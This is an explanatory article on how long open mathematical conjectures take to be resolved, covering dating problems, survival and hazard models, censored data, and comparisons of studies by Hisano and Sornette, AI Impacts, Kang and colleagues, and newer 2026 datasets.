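# How long open mathematical conjectures take to be resolved

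## What counts as resolving a conjecture, and how is the waiting time measured?

A mathematical conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as probably true without having a proof. Its time to resolution is the time between when it is posed and when it is settled, which can be anywhere from months to centuries. In *Reflections on the Millennium Problems*, Trefethen (2026) dates Fermat's Last Theorem from 1637 to 1994 and the Poincaré conjecture from 1904 to 2002. He calls mathematics the only discipline that can pose a problem and solve it unambiguously a century later. A few researchers have collected resolution times for dozens of conjectures, hoping to use them to estimate when today's open conjectures will be resolved. To do that they need a start date and an end date for every conjecture, and choosing these usually involves deciding what to count.

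A conjecture is resolved when someone proves it, refutes it, or shows that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all numbers or all shapes. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) timed 144 conjectures and treated disproofs the same as proofs, a natural choice if the aim is to measure how long a question stays open.

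A statement is independent of a set of axioms if it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's 1878 conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed by 1940 that it cannot be refuted from ZFC, the axiom system on which most of mathematics rests, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from ZFC either. Both results assume that ZFC is free of contradictions. If Cohen's result counts as the resolution, the conjecture was open for 85 years.

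Not everyone would count the continuum hypothesis as resolved in 1963. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, define an open question as a statement for which mathematicians lack a proof or refutation that they accept as establishing its truth or falsity. Read literally, that definition leaves the continuum hypothesis open today. Dean and Naibo also discuss the danger of confusing "unprovable" with "false". ZFC, for example, cannot prove its own consistency, yet the consensus is that it is consistent. Some set theorists therefore look for new axioms that would decide the continuum hypothesis. For a study of waiting times, though, 1963 is the sensible date, because from then on no further work with the accepted axioms could have produced a proof or a refutation.

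### Where the clock starts and stops

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Pierre de Fermat presented it as a proved result rather than a conjecture, writing in the margin of a book that he had a remarkable proof too long to fit there. He never mentioned the general claim again. He almost certainly wrote the note around 1630, according to *Fermat's last theorem* in MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history-of-mathematics archive, though Trefethen gives 1637. The claim became public only in 1670, when Fermat's son published the note after his father's death.

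The end of the wait for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was less clear at the time than the start. Andrew Wiles announced a proof on 23 June 1993, but reviewers found problems. On 4 December he said in a statement that one calculation was incomplete, which essentially withdrew the claim. He and Richard Taylor then tried for months to repair it, without success. Faltings (1995), in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles*, dates the finished proof to September 1994 and notes that it avoids the gap rather than closing it. Wiles sent the new version to three colleagues on 6 October. By April 1995, according to MacTutor, a lecture by Taylor had given the impression that no real doubts remained. In May the *Annals of Mathematics* published Wiles's *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995).

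The wait for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was between 323 years (1670 to 1993) and 365 years (1630 to 1995), depending on which start and finish dates are used. Uncertainty about the start accounts for 40 of the 42 years' difference, and the better-known events of 1993 to 1995 account for the other two.

The choice of end date also matters because an announced proof may be wrong. A list of solved problems compiled in the autumn of 1993 would have included Fermat's Last Theorem a year too early, and according to MacTutor, more than 1,000 false proofs of the theorem were published between 1908 and 1912. Partial progress doesn't shorten the measured waiting time either. Ernst Kummer proved the theorem in 1847 for every exponent in a class called the regular primes, and by 1993 mathematicians had used computers to prove it for every exponent up to 4,000,000, but the conjecture still counted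 as open.

For the Poincaré conjecture, it is the end date that is uncertain. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked, without committing himself to an answer, whether every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point is topologically a sphere. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in three parts between November 2002 and July 2003. Other mathematicians took until about 2006 to write out and check the details. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which had offered a million-dollar prize for the problem in 2000, awarded it in 2010. The wait is therefore 98, 102 or 106 years, depending on whether it is measured to the first posting, the detailed check or the prize.

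Trefethen does not state a rule for choosing finishing dates, but both of his fit one, which is to take the year in which the version of the proof that survived scrutiny first appeared. This is a good rule, but nobody can apply it until the scrutiny is over. Shinichi Mochizuki claimed in 2012 to have proved the abc conjecture, a statement in number theory that dates from the 1980s. *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (2021) reports that a significant number of experts considered the proof wrong or incomplete and a significant number considered it correct. Two careful people could therefore record the abc conjecture differently in a dataset. The same paper notes that mathematicians needed decades to invalidate some of the attempted solutions to Hilbert's sixteenth problem.

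Computer checking can shorten the wait between a proof's release and its acceptance. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and Mathlib is a large library of theorems written in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November 2026, one day after the proof's release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Clay Institute takes longer. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, it requires an eligible publication, a period of at least two years and general acceptance before it considers paying the prize.

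Sometimes only part of a conjecture is resolved. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, turned out in July 2026 to be false in three or more dimensions. Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the two-dimensional case remained open. A data collector can record this as one conjecture refuted after 87 years, or as two conjectures, one refuted and one open. Either choice is defensible if the collector treats every conjecture on the list the same way.

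One piece of work can also help resolve several conjectures. Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by proving part of a larger conjecture about elliptic curves, which grew out of questions Yutaka Taniyama asked in 1955. His proof ended a wait of centuries and went much of the way towards ending another of four decades. Statistical methods for waiting times normally assume that cases are independent, which isn't quite true of conjectures.

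In practice, researchers measure the waiting time in whole years and leave out conjectures they cannot date. Hisano and Sornette took Wikipedia's list of conjectures, looked for the original source of each statement and each resolution, and counted the years between them. They dropped 16 of roughly 160 conjectures because they could not establish one or both dates. An error of a year or two matters far more for a conjecture that stood for three years than for one that stood for a century.

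### The survival function and the hazard rate

The usual summary of waiting times is the survival function, S(t), which is the share of conjectures still open t years after they were posed. If S(50) = 0.6, then 60% of the conjectures were still open after 50 years. The curve starts at 1 and never rises. The age at which it reaches 0.5 is the half-life, when half the conjectures have been resolved. Bergal plots this curve in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page published by the research group AI Impacts.

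The hazard rate is the chance per year that somebody resolves a conjecture that is still open. Suppose that 20 of an original 100 conjectures are still open, and mathematicians settle two of them in the following year. That is only 2% of the original hundred, but the hazard rate is about 10%, because it counts only the 20 that were still open. In symbols, h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which the curve S(t) is falling divided by its height.

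The simplest assumption anyone can make is that the hazard rate is the same every year, whatever the conjecture's age. Write λ for that constant, and take 1,000 conjectures with λ = 0.02. About 20 fall in the first year, which leaves 980. About 2% of those fall in the second year, which leaves 960, and so on, with the number shrinking by a factor of 0.98 each time. Make the steps shorter and shorter and the repeated multiplication turns into a smooth curve:

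S(t) = exp(−λt)

In this exponential model, the mean waiting time is 1/λ, here 50 years, and the half-life is ln 2/λ, or 0.69 times the mean, here about 35 years. The half-life is shorter because a minority of very long waits raises the mean. With these numbers, 37% of the conjectures are still open after 50 years, 14% after 100 and about 2% after 200. A half-life of 100 years therefore means slower progress than a mean of 100 years, and the two are easy to confuse.

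Under the model, a conjecture's age does not help predict how much longer it will stay open. At λ = 0.02, an open conjecture has an 18% chance of being resolved within the next decade and an expected further wait of 50 years, whether it was posed 150 years ago or yesterday.

### Conjectures that are still open

Any representative list of conjectures includes some that are still open. In 1900, for example, someone timing Fermat's Last Theorem from 1637 could have recorded its waiting time only as "more than 263 years". Statisticians call this a censored observation, meaning that they know only the minimum waiting time. Hisano and Sornette had 84 open conjectures and 60 resolved ones. They measured the age of each open conjecture in 2012 and plotted those ages as a separate curve. Bergal combined open and resolved conjectures in one curve, using a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published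 in 1958.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator estimates the survival function S(t) in steps, one for each age at which a conjecture was resolved. For each of these ages, n is the number of conjectures still open and under observation just before that age, and d is the number resolved at that age. The share that stayed open is 1 − d/n, and the estimate of S(t) is the product of these shares for ages up to t. A censored conjecture counts towards n until the age at which its record stops, and its removal does not lower the estimate.

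In an invented example, mathematicians resolved three of five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 90 years. The other two are still open, one after 60 years and one after 150.

| Age in years | Open just before | Event | Share getting through | Kaplan–Meier S(t) | Exponential S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | resolution | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 4 | resolution | 3/4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 3 | record stops, still open | – | 0.6 | 0.60 |
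| 90 | 2 | resolution | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 150 | 1 | record stops, still open | – | 0.3 | 0.28 |

The curve drops to 0.8, then to 0.6, and stays there at age 60 because no conjecture was resolved at that age. Only two conjectures are still under observation after that, so the next resolution, at 90, halves the curve to 0.3. There is no estimate past 150 years because none of the five has been observed for longer. The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve often has big steps that rest on one or two cases.

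The method also assumes that the conjecture whose record stops at 60 years has the same later prospects as the conjectures still under observation at that age. The record of an open conjecture stops at the date of data collection, so this one was posed 60 years before that date. The method therefore assumes that conjectures from different eras face the same hazard rate at the same age.

The last column of the table comes from fitting the exponential model to the same five conjectures. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data as a function of the hazard rate λ. A conjecture resolved at age t contributes λ exp(−λt) to it, and one still open at age t contributes exp(−λt), the probability of lasting at least that long. The product of the five terms is λ³ exp(−350λ), where 350 is the sum of all five ages (10 + 40 + 90 + 60 + 150). This is largest at λ = 3/350, so the estimated hazard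 rate is the number of resolutions divided by the total exposure, the years during which a resolution could have happened. That is 0.0086 a year, which gives a mean wait of 117 years and a half-life of 81.

Three resolutions are too few to estimate the mean waiting time precisely. The usual large-sample formula, though crude for so few events, gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 360 years.

If the two open conjectures are left out, the estimate falls from 117 years to 47, the average of the 10, 40 and 90 years that the three solved ones took. The open conjectures account for 210 of the 350 years of exposure and none of the resolutions, so omitting them removes most of the evidence that these problems are slow to resolve. Counting them as resolved on the day of data collection gives 350/5 = 70 years, which is still too low because their true waits are longer than 60 and 150 years by an unknown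 amount. Hisano and Sornette recount that a reader of *New Scientist* objected to the omission of open problems from an estimate the magazine printed in 2010, which was based on 18 solved problems.

More data of the same kind would not fix this. The 1,000 conjectures in the earlier example had a constant hazard rate of 0.02 and a true mean of 50 years. If they all date from 25 years ago, mathematicians will have resolved about 393 by now, after an average of 11.5 years. This average has a very small margin of error, but the true mean is more than four times as long. Including the 607 open conjectures, at 25 years of exposure each, brings the total exposure to about 19,700 years, and dividing 393 resolutions by that total gives the correct rate of 0.02. The average of the solved cases is too low because it includes only conjectures resolved within 25 years.

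## What have the studies of waiting times found?

Two teams have each fitted a resolution rate to a list of well-known conjectures that included open ones. One team found that mathematicians resolve about 1% of the open conjectures each year, which gives a half-life of 69 years. The other found a rate of about 0.6%, which gives a half-life of 117 years. Two other studies timed only solved problems.

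### Studies of solved problems only

The earliest of these was a short magazine piece. In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland took 18 solved mathematical problems for *New Scientist* and counted the years from the statement of each problem to its proof. They then built a cumulative curve, which gives the share of the problems solved within any number of years. From this they put the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024 at roughly 50%. (P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.)

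The curve is based on 18 problems, so each one moves it by more than five percentage points. Besides the complaint about the missing open problems, Hisano and Sornette recount D. Bolton's objection, made in the magazine in February 2011, that past waiting times are a guide to future ones only if the underlying process stays the same. Mathematics now has far more people and better tools than a century or two ago.

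Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) compiled a longer list of the same kind in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*. They mainly studied whether knowledge grows exponentially, and most of their evidence came from citations among 213 million publications. They used the conjectures as a secondary check. If mathematicians were getting much faster at proving conjectures, the waits should have become shorter over the decades.

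Kang and colleagues used a Wikipedia list and expert advice to collect 61 conjectures proved since 1960. When a date was uncertain, they used the middle of the possible range. They left out open and refuted conjectures, saying that no waiting time was available for them. This is true only of the open ones, since refutations have dates too.

Their supplementary table lists both dates for each conjecture, so readers can calculate the waits. For 60 of the 61, the mean is about 55 years and the median is 33. The shortest wait is two years, for the 1973 art gallery problem, about how many guards are needed to watch every corner of a room. The longest is 387 years, for Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Kepler's conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem (357 years) and Goldbach's weak conjecture (271 years) together make up almost a third of the total waiting time. Without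 those three, the mean drops to 40 years.

Kang and colleagues looked for a trend by averaging the waits of all conjectures proved in the same year, which gave 32 yearly averages. Two rank correlations showed only a weak relationship between the year of proof and the length of the wait, and two trend tests showed no significant change. The researchers concluded that mathematicians have been working through conjectures at a steady pace.

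This is weak evidence for a steady pace. The yearly averages range from 3 years in 1990, when the only entry is a conjecture from 1987, to 221 years in 1998, when one of the two entries is Kepler's. With that much scatter in 32 figures, a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed. The median wait in the table rose from about 24 years for conjectures proved by 1990 to about 37 for those proved later, though that difference may also be due to chance.

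### Comparing solved conjectures with open ones

Hisano and Sornette wanted to use the 84 open conjectures on their list as well as the 60 solved ones, because the ages of the open ones contain information about the survival function.

Suppose that mathematicians pose ten conjectures every year and that 60% of conjectures last at least 50 years. Today there should then be about six open conjectures aged 50 for every ten brand-new ones. In general, the number of open conjectures of age t is proportional to S(t), the share that survive to that age. Write B(t) for the share of today's open conjectures that are older than t, and m for the mean time to resolution. Then

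S(t) = −m B′(t)

This is the Palm–Khinchin relation, a standard result about events that occur at random times. (The 2012 preprint prints it with the two curves swapped, but its derivation gives the version here.) The two curves agree only when the distribution is exponential, in which case S(t) = B(t) = exp(−λt). Comparing the waits of solved conjectures with the ages of open ones therefore tests the exponential model.

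The comparison needs correcting because mathematicians don't pose conjectures at a steady rate. The number of stated conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list grew by about 2% a year, tripling every 55 years. They used world population, which grew at about 1.8% a year after 1750, as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians.

A growing list contains few old conjectures because mathematicians posed few conjectures long ago. Even if none were ever resolved, there would be about 2% fewer open conjectures for each additional year of age. Both curves should therefore fall at least as fast as exp(−0.02t), however hard the conjectures are.

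The curve for open conjectures lay above this limit, and Hisano and Sornette concluded that the list was missing many conjectures with intermediate waiting times. They tried to reduce the problem by dropping every conjecture with a wait or an age below 20 years, which left 42 of the 60 solved conjectures and 80 of the 84 open ones. Both curves then lay on the 2% line, apart from the four longest waits, and a higher threshold made little difference. Because the curves now agreed, Hisano and Sornette took the distribution of long waits to be close to exponential.

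The 2% line shows how fast the list of conjectures grew, not how fast they were resolved. Hisano and Sornette fitted a resolution rate of 0.01 to the data after removing the short-lived conjectures. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, mistakenly says that a rate of 0.02 fits even better once those conjectures are gone.

### Four distributions that fit about equally well

To find that rate, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures. They drew random posing dates that became 2% more frequent each year, and drew each conjecture's time to resolution from a chosen distribution. They compared the simulated waits and ages with the real ones. They tried four families of distribution, adjusting each to match the curves and the ratio of 42 solved conjectures to 80 open ones.

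A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level. The Burr type III distribution can have a very heavy tail, which makes extremely long waits fairly common. The last three columns below are calculated from the parameters that Hisano and Sornette published, with time in years.

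| Distribution | Fitted parameters | Half-life | Mean | Still open after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | λ = 0.01 | 69 | 100 | 14% |
| Lognormal | μ = 4.2, σ = 1.2 | 67 | 137 | 18% |
| Inverse Gaussian | λ = 170, μ = 72.25 | 60 | 72 | 2% |
| Burr type III | c = 0.5, d = 3 | 15 | infinite | 19% |

Distributions that tail off like an exponential seemed to fit slightly better, but Hisano and Sornette found no significant difference between the four distributions, so they chose the simplest, the exponential. The table shows how much the estimated waits depend on that choice. The Burr distribution implies that mathematicians resolve half of all conjectures within 15 years, but that the average wait is infinite. The data can't rule this out, partly because the 20-year threshold removed most of the evidence about short waits.

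A short calculation shows where the published rate of 0.01 comes from. If a share λ of the open conjectures is resolved each year, the number of new solutions per year is λ times the number of open conjectures. In a list that keeps growing at 2% a year, the number of solved conjectures must also grow by 2% a year. With 80 open conjectures and 42 solved ones, λ × 80 = 0.02 × 42, which gives λ = 0.0105, close to the published rate.

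The same calculation on the full list of 60 solved and 84 open conjectures gives λ = 0.014 and a half-life of 49 years. In the exponential model, the threshold should not change the ratio of solved to open conjectures, so the shift from 69 years to 49 suggests that the model doesn't fit the list well.

The slopes of the curves are also a problem. If conjectures grow at 2% a year and are resolved at 1% a year, both curves should fall at about 3% a year. Hisano and Sornette report that the curves follow the 2% line, which taken literally would mean that nobody resolves conjectures. Gaps in the list or uneven growth could explain the discrepancy. The 1% resolution rate also depends heavily on the ratio of 42 to 80, and that ratio depends on which conjectures Wikipedia's editors listed.

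Hisano and Sornette point out that about half a dozen solved conjectures depart clearly from their best model, that steady exponential growth is too simple, and that the list probably lacks many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades. In their abstract, they write that the process is too unstable, and the data too few, for a meaningful conclusion, and that they "cannot really reject" an exponential with a rate of 0.01. This is a much weaker claim than having established one. Lipton also stresses that their overall verdict is negative.

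The journal version did not change that verdict. Hisano and Sornette published it in 2013 as *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* in Viewpoint, a column of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* that welcomes disagreement and controversy. They rewrote the opening and chose a new title that puts the difficulties first. The abstract on record for the article is the preprint's, with the same rate of 0.01 a year and mean of 100 years, so they evidently stood by both the estimate and the warning.

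### The AI Impacts curve

AI Impacts used a simpler method. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and in 2020 it updated the ones whose status had changed. Bergal estimated the survival function with the Kaplan–Meier estimator and fitted an exponential curve to it in Google Sheets, which gave a half-life of 117 years.

The spreadsheet function LOGEST fitted a curve of the form y = b × mᵗ to the survival curve. It takes the logarithm of each height, which turns an exponential into a straight line, and then finds the line with the smallest sum of squared distances from the points. The slope of that line gives the yearly factor m. A half-life of 117 years corresponds to m = 0.994, so the share of conjectures still open shrinks by about 0.6% a year.

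Bergal left out the last point, at 750 years, because the survival curve reaches zero there and zero has no logarithm. A Kaplan–Meier curve falls to zero when the conjecture with the longest record has been resolved, because the last step then multiplies the estimate by zero. Judging from the graph, Bergal thought the missing point fitted the exponential reasonably well. On the fitted curve, about 1% of conjectures are still open after 750 years, so a zero at that age is not very surprising, though a single conjecture is a weak test of the fit.

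Fitting a line to logarithms also gives a lot of weight to the oldest conjectures. A drop from 2% to 1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 50%, although the first may rest on one conjecture and the second on dozens. Bergal warns that the late part of the curve has few data points and could easily be inaccurate. Dividing the number of resolutions by the total years of exposure, as in the previous section, would have weighted every conjecture's record properly.

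By default, LOGEST also fits the starting height b, so the curve need not start at 1. If it doesn't, 117 years is the time the curve takes to halve, but not exactly the age by which mathematicians have resolved half the conjectures. Bergal gives no margin of error for the fit and cautions that the conjectures people remember may not be typical.

### Two meanings of "about 100 years"

Hisano and Sornette report an average wait of 100 years. Bergal's summary gives a half-life of "about 100 years", rounded from 117. The two results sound as if they agree, but one is a mean and the other a half-life. Converting them takes one line each:

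- A rate of 0.01 a year gives a mean of 1/0.01 = 100 years and a half-life of 0.693/0.01 = 69 years.
- A half-life of 117 years gives a rate of 0.693/117 = 0.0059 a year and a mean of 1/0.0059 = 169 years.

| Study | Conjectures | Rate per year | Half-life in years | Mean in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman and Courtland | 18 solved | – | – | – |
| Hisano and Sornette | 60 solved and 84 open; 42 and 80 after the cut | 0.010 | 69 | 100 |
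| Bergal | solved and open, from Wikipedia | 0.0059 | 117 | 169 |
| Kang and colleagues | 61 proved since 1960 | – | 33 (median of proved cases) | 55 (mean of proved cases) |

Kang and colleagues' figures are in the same units as the others, but they cover only conjectures that have been resolved. Their figure of 55 years therefore doesn't estimate how long a new conjecture will take to be resolved, and it can't be converted into a hazard rate of 1/55.

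Hisano and Sornette's resolution rate is 1.7 times AI Impacts' rate. Of 100 conjectures posed today, 37 would still be open after a century at the faster rate and 55 at the slower rate. After two centuries, 14 and 31 would still be open. A conjecture that is open now has a 9.5% chance of being resolved within ten years at the faster rate and a 5.8% chance at the slower rate.

Chance could account for some of the gap. Even if the exponential model is exactly right, random variation gives a rate based on 42 resolutions a 95% range of roughly 0.007 to 0.014. AI Impacts' 0.0059 is a little below that range. The methods also differ. Hisano and Sornette discarded waits below 20 years and matched a ratio under an assumed growth rate, while Bergal fitted a line that is strongly influenced by a few very old conjectures.

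The two estimates are also not fully independent, since both use lists from Wikipedia that probably share many conjectures. The two different methods give half-lives of the same order of magnitude for these similar lists of famous problems, but neither figure necessarily applies to conjectures in general.

### Newer and larger collections

The samples in these studies are small because somebody has to find two dates for every conjecture. Sempere (2023) built another dataset from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to test Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a first success from the number of trials that have failed. Sempere also suggested taking the list as it stood in 2015 and checking how many of its problems had since been solved. This would be a better design because it would fix the sample before anyone knew the outcomes, but Sempere did not do it because checking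 every problem would have taken too long.

Much larger collections appeared in 2026. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gathers 12,151 records of open research problems from 62 sources, 93% of them in mathematics. It gives the year the problem was posed for 3,389 records. The earliest is from 1611, and more than half are from 2010 or later. By contrast, fewer than one in twenty of the open conjectures on Hisano and Sornette's list were under 20 years old.

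The OpenFrontiers records can't yet be used to estimate a survival curve. Yao and colleagues labeled only 41 of them as solved and did not assess the status of 46%. A record marked "open" was listed as open in its source on some date and may not have been checked since. Yao and colleagues also did not merge duplicates, so the same conjecture can appear more than once.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, list many reported resolutions, but they count open conjectures only where an AI-assisted paper dealt with one. They used a language model to search 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 for open problems that authors had worked on with substantial help from AI. The search produced 717 records, of which 510 are labelled "fully resolved", 93 "partially resolved" and 103 "open". The year the problem was posed is known for 329 records, and 36 of these problems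 were posed in 2026.

The labels come from the authors' own descriptions, and Jin and colleagues warn that these labels are not independent checks. Some would badly distort a study of waiting times. Their table of the 50 oldest resolved problems lists the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem as "proved", with a date of 1913. Srinivasa Ramanujan conjectured it that year, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948, so the wait was 35 years, not 113. The table also lists Borsuk's problem of 1933 as disproved, although Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai had already found counterexamples in high dimensions in 1993.

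*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes OpenConjecture, the most promising of the new collections for studying waiting times. The dataset is updated weekly with conjectures posed in new mathematics preprints. The snapshot of 21 June 2026 began with 3,030 conjectures that a language model had labelled as open. Removing those from papers outside mathematics left 2,261, and a second check with a stronger model left 1,924.

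Nearly all of these conjectures are too recent to provide evidence about long waits, but they have clear starting dates and didn't have to be famous to be listed. At Hisano and Sornette's rate, mathematicians would resolve about 19 of the 1,924 in a year, and at AI Impacts' rate about 11. Following these conjectures for a few years would show whether rates estimated from famous problems are roughly right for ordinary ones.

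## Is a conjecture equally likely to be resolved in any year?

Under the exponential model, a conjecture that has been open for 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. Conjectures differ in difficulty, though, and mathematicians tend to resolve the easy ones early, so the hazard rate should fall with age. At the same time, far more people do mathematics now than a century ago, which should raise the hazard rate. These effects can cancel, making the survival curve look exponential even though the remaining conjectures are increasingly difficult.

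### Easy conjectures leave the list first

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 conjectures posed in the same year, half are easy, with a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 0.002. The average hazard rate at the start is 0.026.

| Age in years | Easy ones still open | Hard ones still open | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 0.026 |
| 25 | 143 | 476 | 0.013 |
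| 50 | 41 | 452 | 0.0060 |
| 100 | 3 | 409 | 0.0024 |
| 200 | 0 | 335 | 0.0020 |

After a century, the average chance that a still-open conjecture will be resolved in a given year has fallen by about nine-tenths, although no conjecture has become harder. Someone who had only the dates might think mathematicians had lost interest in old problems.

Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of people released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release. This can happen even if each person's risk is constant, because high-risk people return to prison early and the observed rate among those still free falls towards that of the low-risk group.

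Real conjectures don't come in just two kinds, so a model with a continuous spread of rates is more realistic. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, mainly because the algebra works out. Suppose the share of conjectures with hazard rate λ is proportional to

λ^(a−1) exp(−bλ)

The mean rate is a/b. The number a controls the spread (the standard deviation is the mean divided by √a), and b is a number of years. A conjecture with rate λ stays open for t years with probability exp(−λt). Multiplying the two expressions gives the mix of rates among the conjectures still open at age t:

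λ^(a−1) exp(−(b + t)λ)

This is another gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b. The average hazard rate at age t is therefore a/(b + t), which falls every year. Averaging exp(−λt) over the original distribution gives the survival function:

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a

With a = 1 and b = 50, for example, the average hazard rate starts at 0.02 and falls to 0.01 by age 50 and 0.005 by age 150. About 33% of the conjectures are still open after 100 years and 20% after 200. With a constant rate of 0.02, 14% would still be open after 100 years and 2% after 200.

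A moderate spread in difficulty would be hard to detect in the existing data. If a = 4 and b = 400, the mean rate is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.005. After 100 years, 41% of conjectures would still be open, compared with 37% if every conjecture had a rate of 0.01. Hisano and Sornette used a list of 144 conjectures. In a sample of that size, the margin of error would be larger than this four-point difference, even if every conjecture had been followed for the full century. Conjectures could therefore differ greatly in difficulty even though the exponential fits that list decently.

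A falling average hazard rate doesn't show whether the hazard rate of any one conjecture is rising or falling, even if the survival curve is measured perfectly. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) studies how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, but the mathematics applies to any waiting time. The paper considers survival curves of the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). With β = 1, this is the gamma curve above with a = 1 and b = h. For any β up to 1, the curve could come from cases that each have a constant hazard rate, with rates differing between cases. The same curve could also come from cases whose individual hazard rates rise over time, given a different mix of difficulties.

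Zhao's remedy for AI agents is to run the same task several times and check how often the runs agree. This is impossible for conjectures because each can be resolved only once. Zhao notes that economists facing the same problem use information about each case that is relevant to its risk. For conjectures, that information would be a measure of difficulty fixed before anyone knew the outcome.

Paul Erdős offered prizes for hundreds of his own problems, from $25 to thousands of dollars, depending on how hard he thought each one was, according to Nautilus' *Cash for Math* (2017). If he judged difficulty well, the $25 problems should generally have been solved first, and an open problem's chance of being solved in a given year should fall less with age among problems with the same prize than among all his prize problems.

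The payments that Nautilus reports are too few to show whether a conjecture is equally likely to be resolved in any year. In 1998 the mathematicians Ronald Graham and Fan Chung published a book of about 200 of Erdős's problems in graph theory, and by June 2017 they had paid prizes for three. A hazard rate of 0.01 per year would mean about 35 resolutions among 200 problems in 19 years, but the count of payments leaves out any solved problem that carried no prize.

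Prizes can also change how much effort people put into a problem. Endre Szemerédi won $1,000 in 1974 for solving a problem, and Graham recalled that Szemerédi had taken it up because he could use the money. A large prize may therefore indicate that a problem is hard but also speed up its solution, so solution times would understate how much harder such problems are.

### Forecasting from age alone

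Laplace's rule of succession gives an extreme version of the falling hazard rate. Suppose you know only that a conjecture has been open for n years. Assume it has a fixed chance p of being resolved in any year, and that before the first year every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely.

For a given p, the conjecture stays open for m years with probability (1 − p)^m. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(m + 1). The chance of staying open for n years is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the chance of staying open for n + k years is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a conjecture already open for n years will last another k:

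(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

The chance that somebody resolves it within those k years is whatever is left:

k/(n + k + 1)

For a conjecture that has been open for n years, the chance of resolution within k more years reaches one half when k = n + 1, so the median further wait is about the conjecture's present age. A conjecture that has stood for 100 years has an even chance of standing for another 101. The mean further wait is infinite, because very small values of p, the yearly chance of resolution, remain possible.

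Laplace's rule works badly for young conjectures. With n = 0 and k = 1, it gives a 50% chance of resolution in the first year, which is probably far too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* raises the same objection. If all 1,924 recent conjectures in the OpenConjecture dataset were brand new, the rule would predict about 960 resolutions within a year, while the rates fitted to famous conjectures would predict 11 to 19.

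Sempere, in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, suggests correcting this with "pseudo-counts", such as imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. With 49 extra years, the chance becomes k/(n + k + 50), which is what the gamma model gives for a = 1 and b = 50. Laplace's rule is the same model with b = 1, which amounts to assuming that a typical new conjecture will last about a year. The correction works only if the number of extra years has some basis, such as the record of similar conjectures.

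The table compares the chance of resolution within the next ten years under four models.

| Present age in years | Constant rate of 0.02 | Half easy, half hard | Gamma, a = 1, b = 50 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 21% | 17% | 91% |
| 10 | 18% | 16% | 14% | 48% |
| 50 | 18% | 5% | 9% | 16% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| 300 | 18% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

For a new conjecture, the constant rate and the two mixtures give nearly the same chance of resolution, while Laplace's rule gives a very different one. By age 300, Laplace's rule and the mixtures give similar chances, and the constant rate gives one more than five times as high. Age therefore matters most for very old problems, which have the least data.

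The forecast from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the first starts by assuming that all values of the chance of an earthquake per decade are equally likely, while the second assumes this about the chance per year. Before any observations, the first assumption implies a 50% chance of a quiet decade and the second only 9%.

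Sevilla and Erdil cut time into ever smaller pieces until the answer settles down. If nothing has happened for T years, the chance that nothing happens for another t years is then

1/(1 + t/T)

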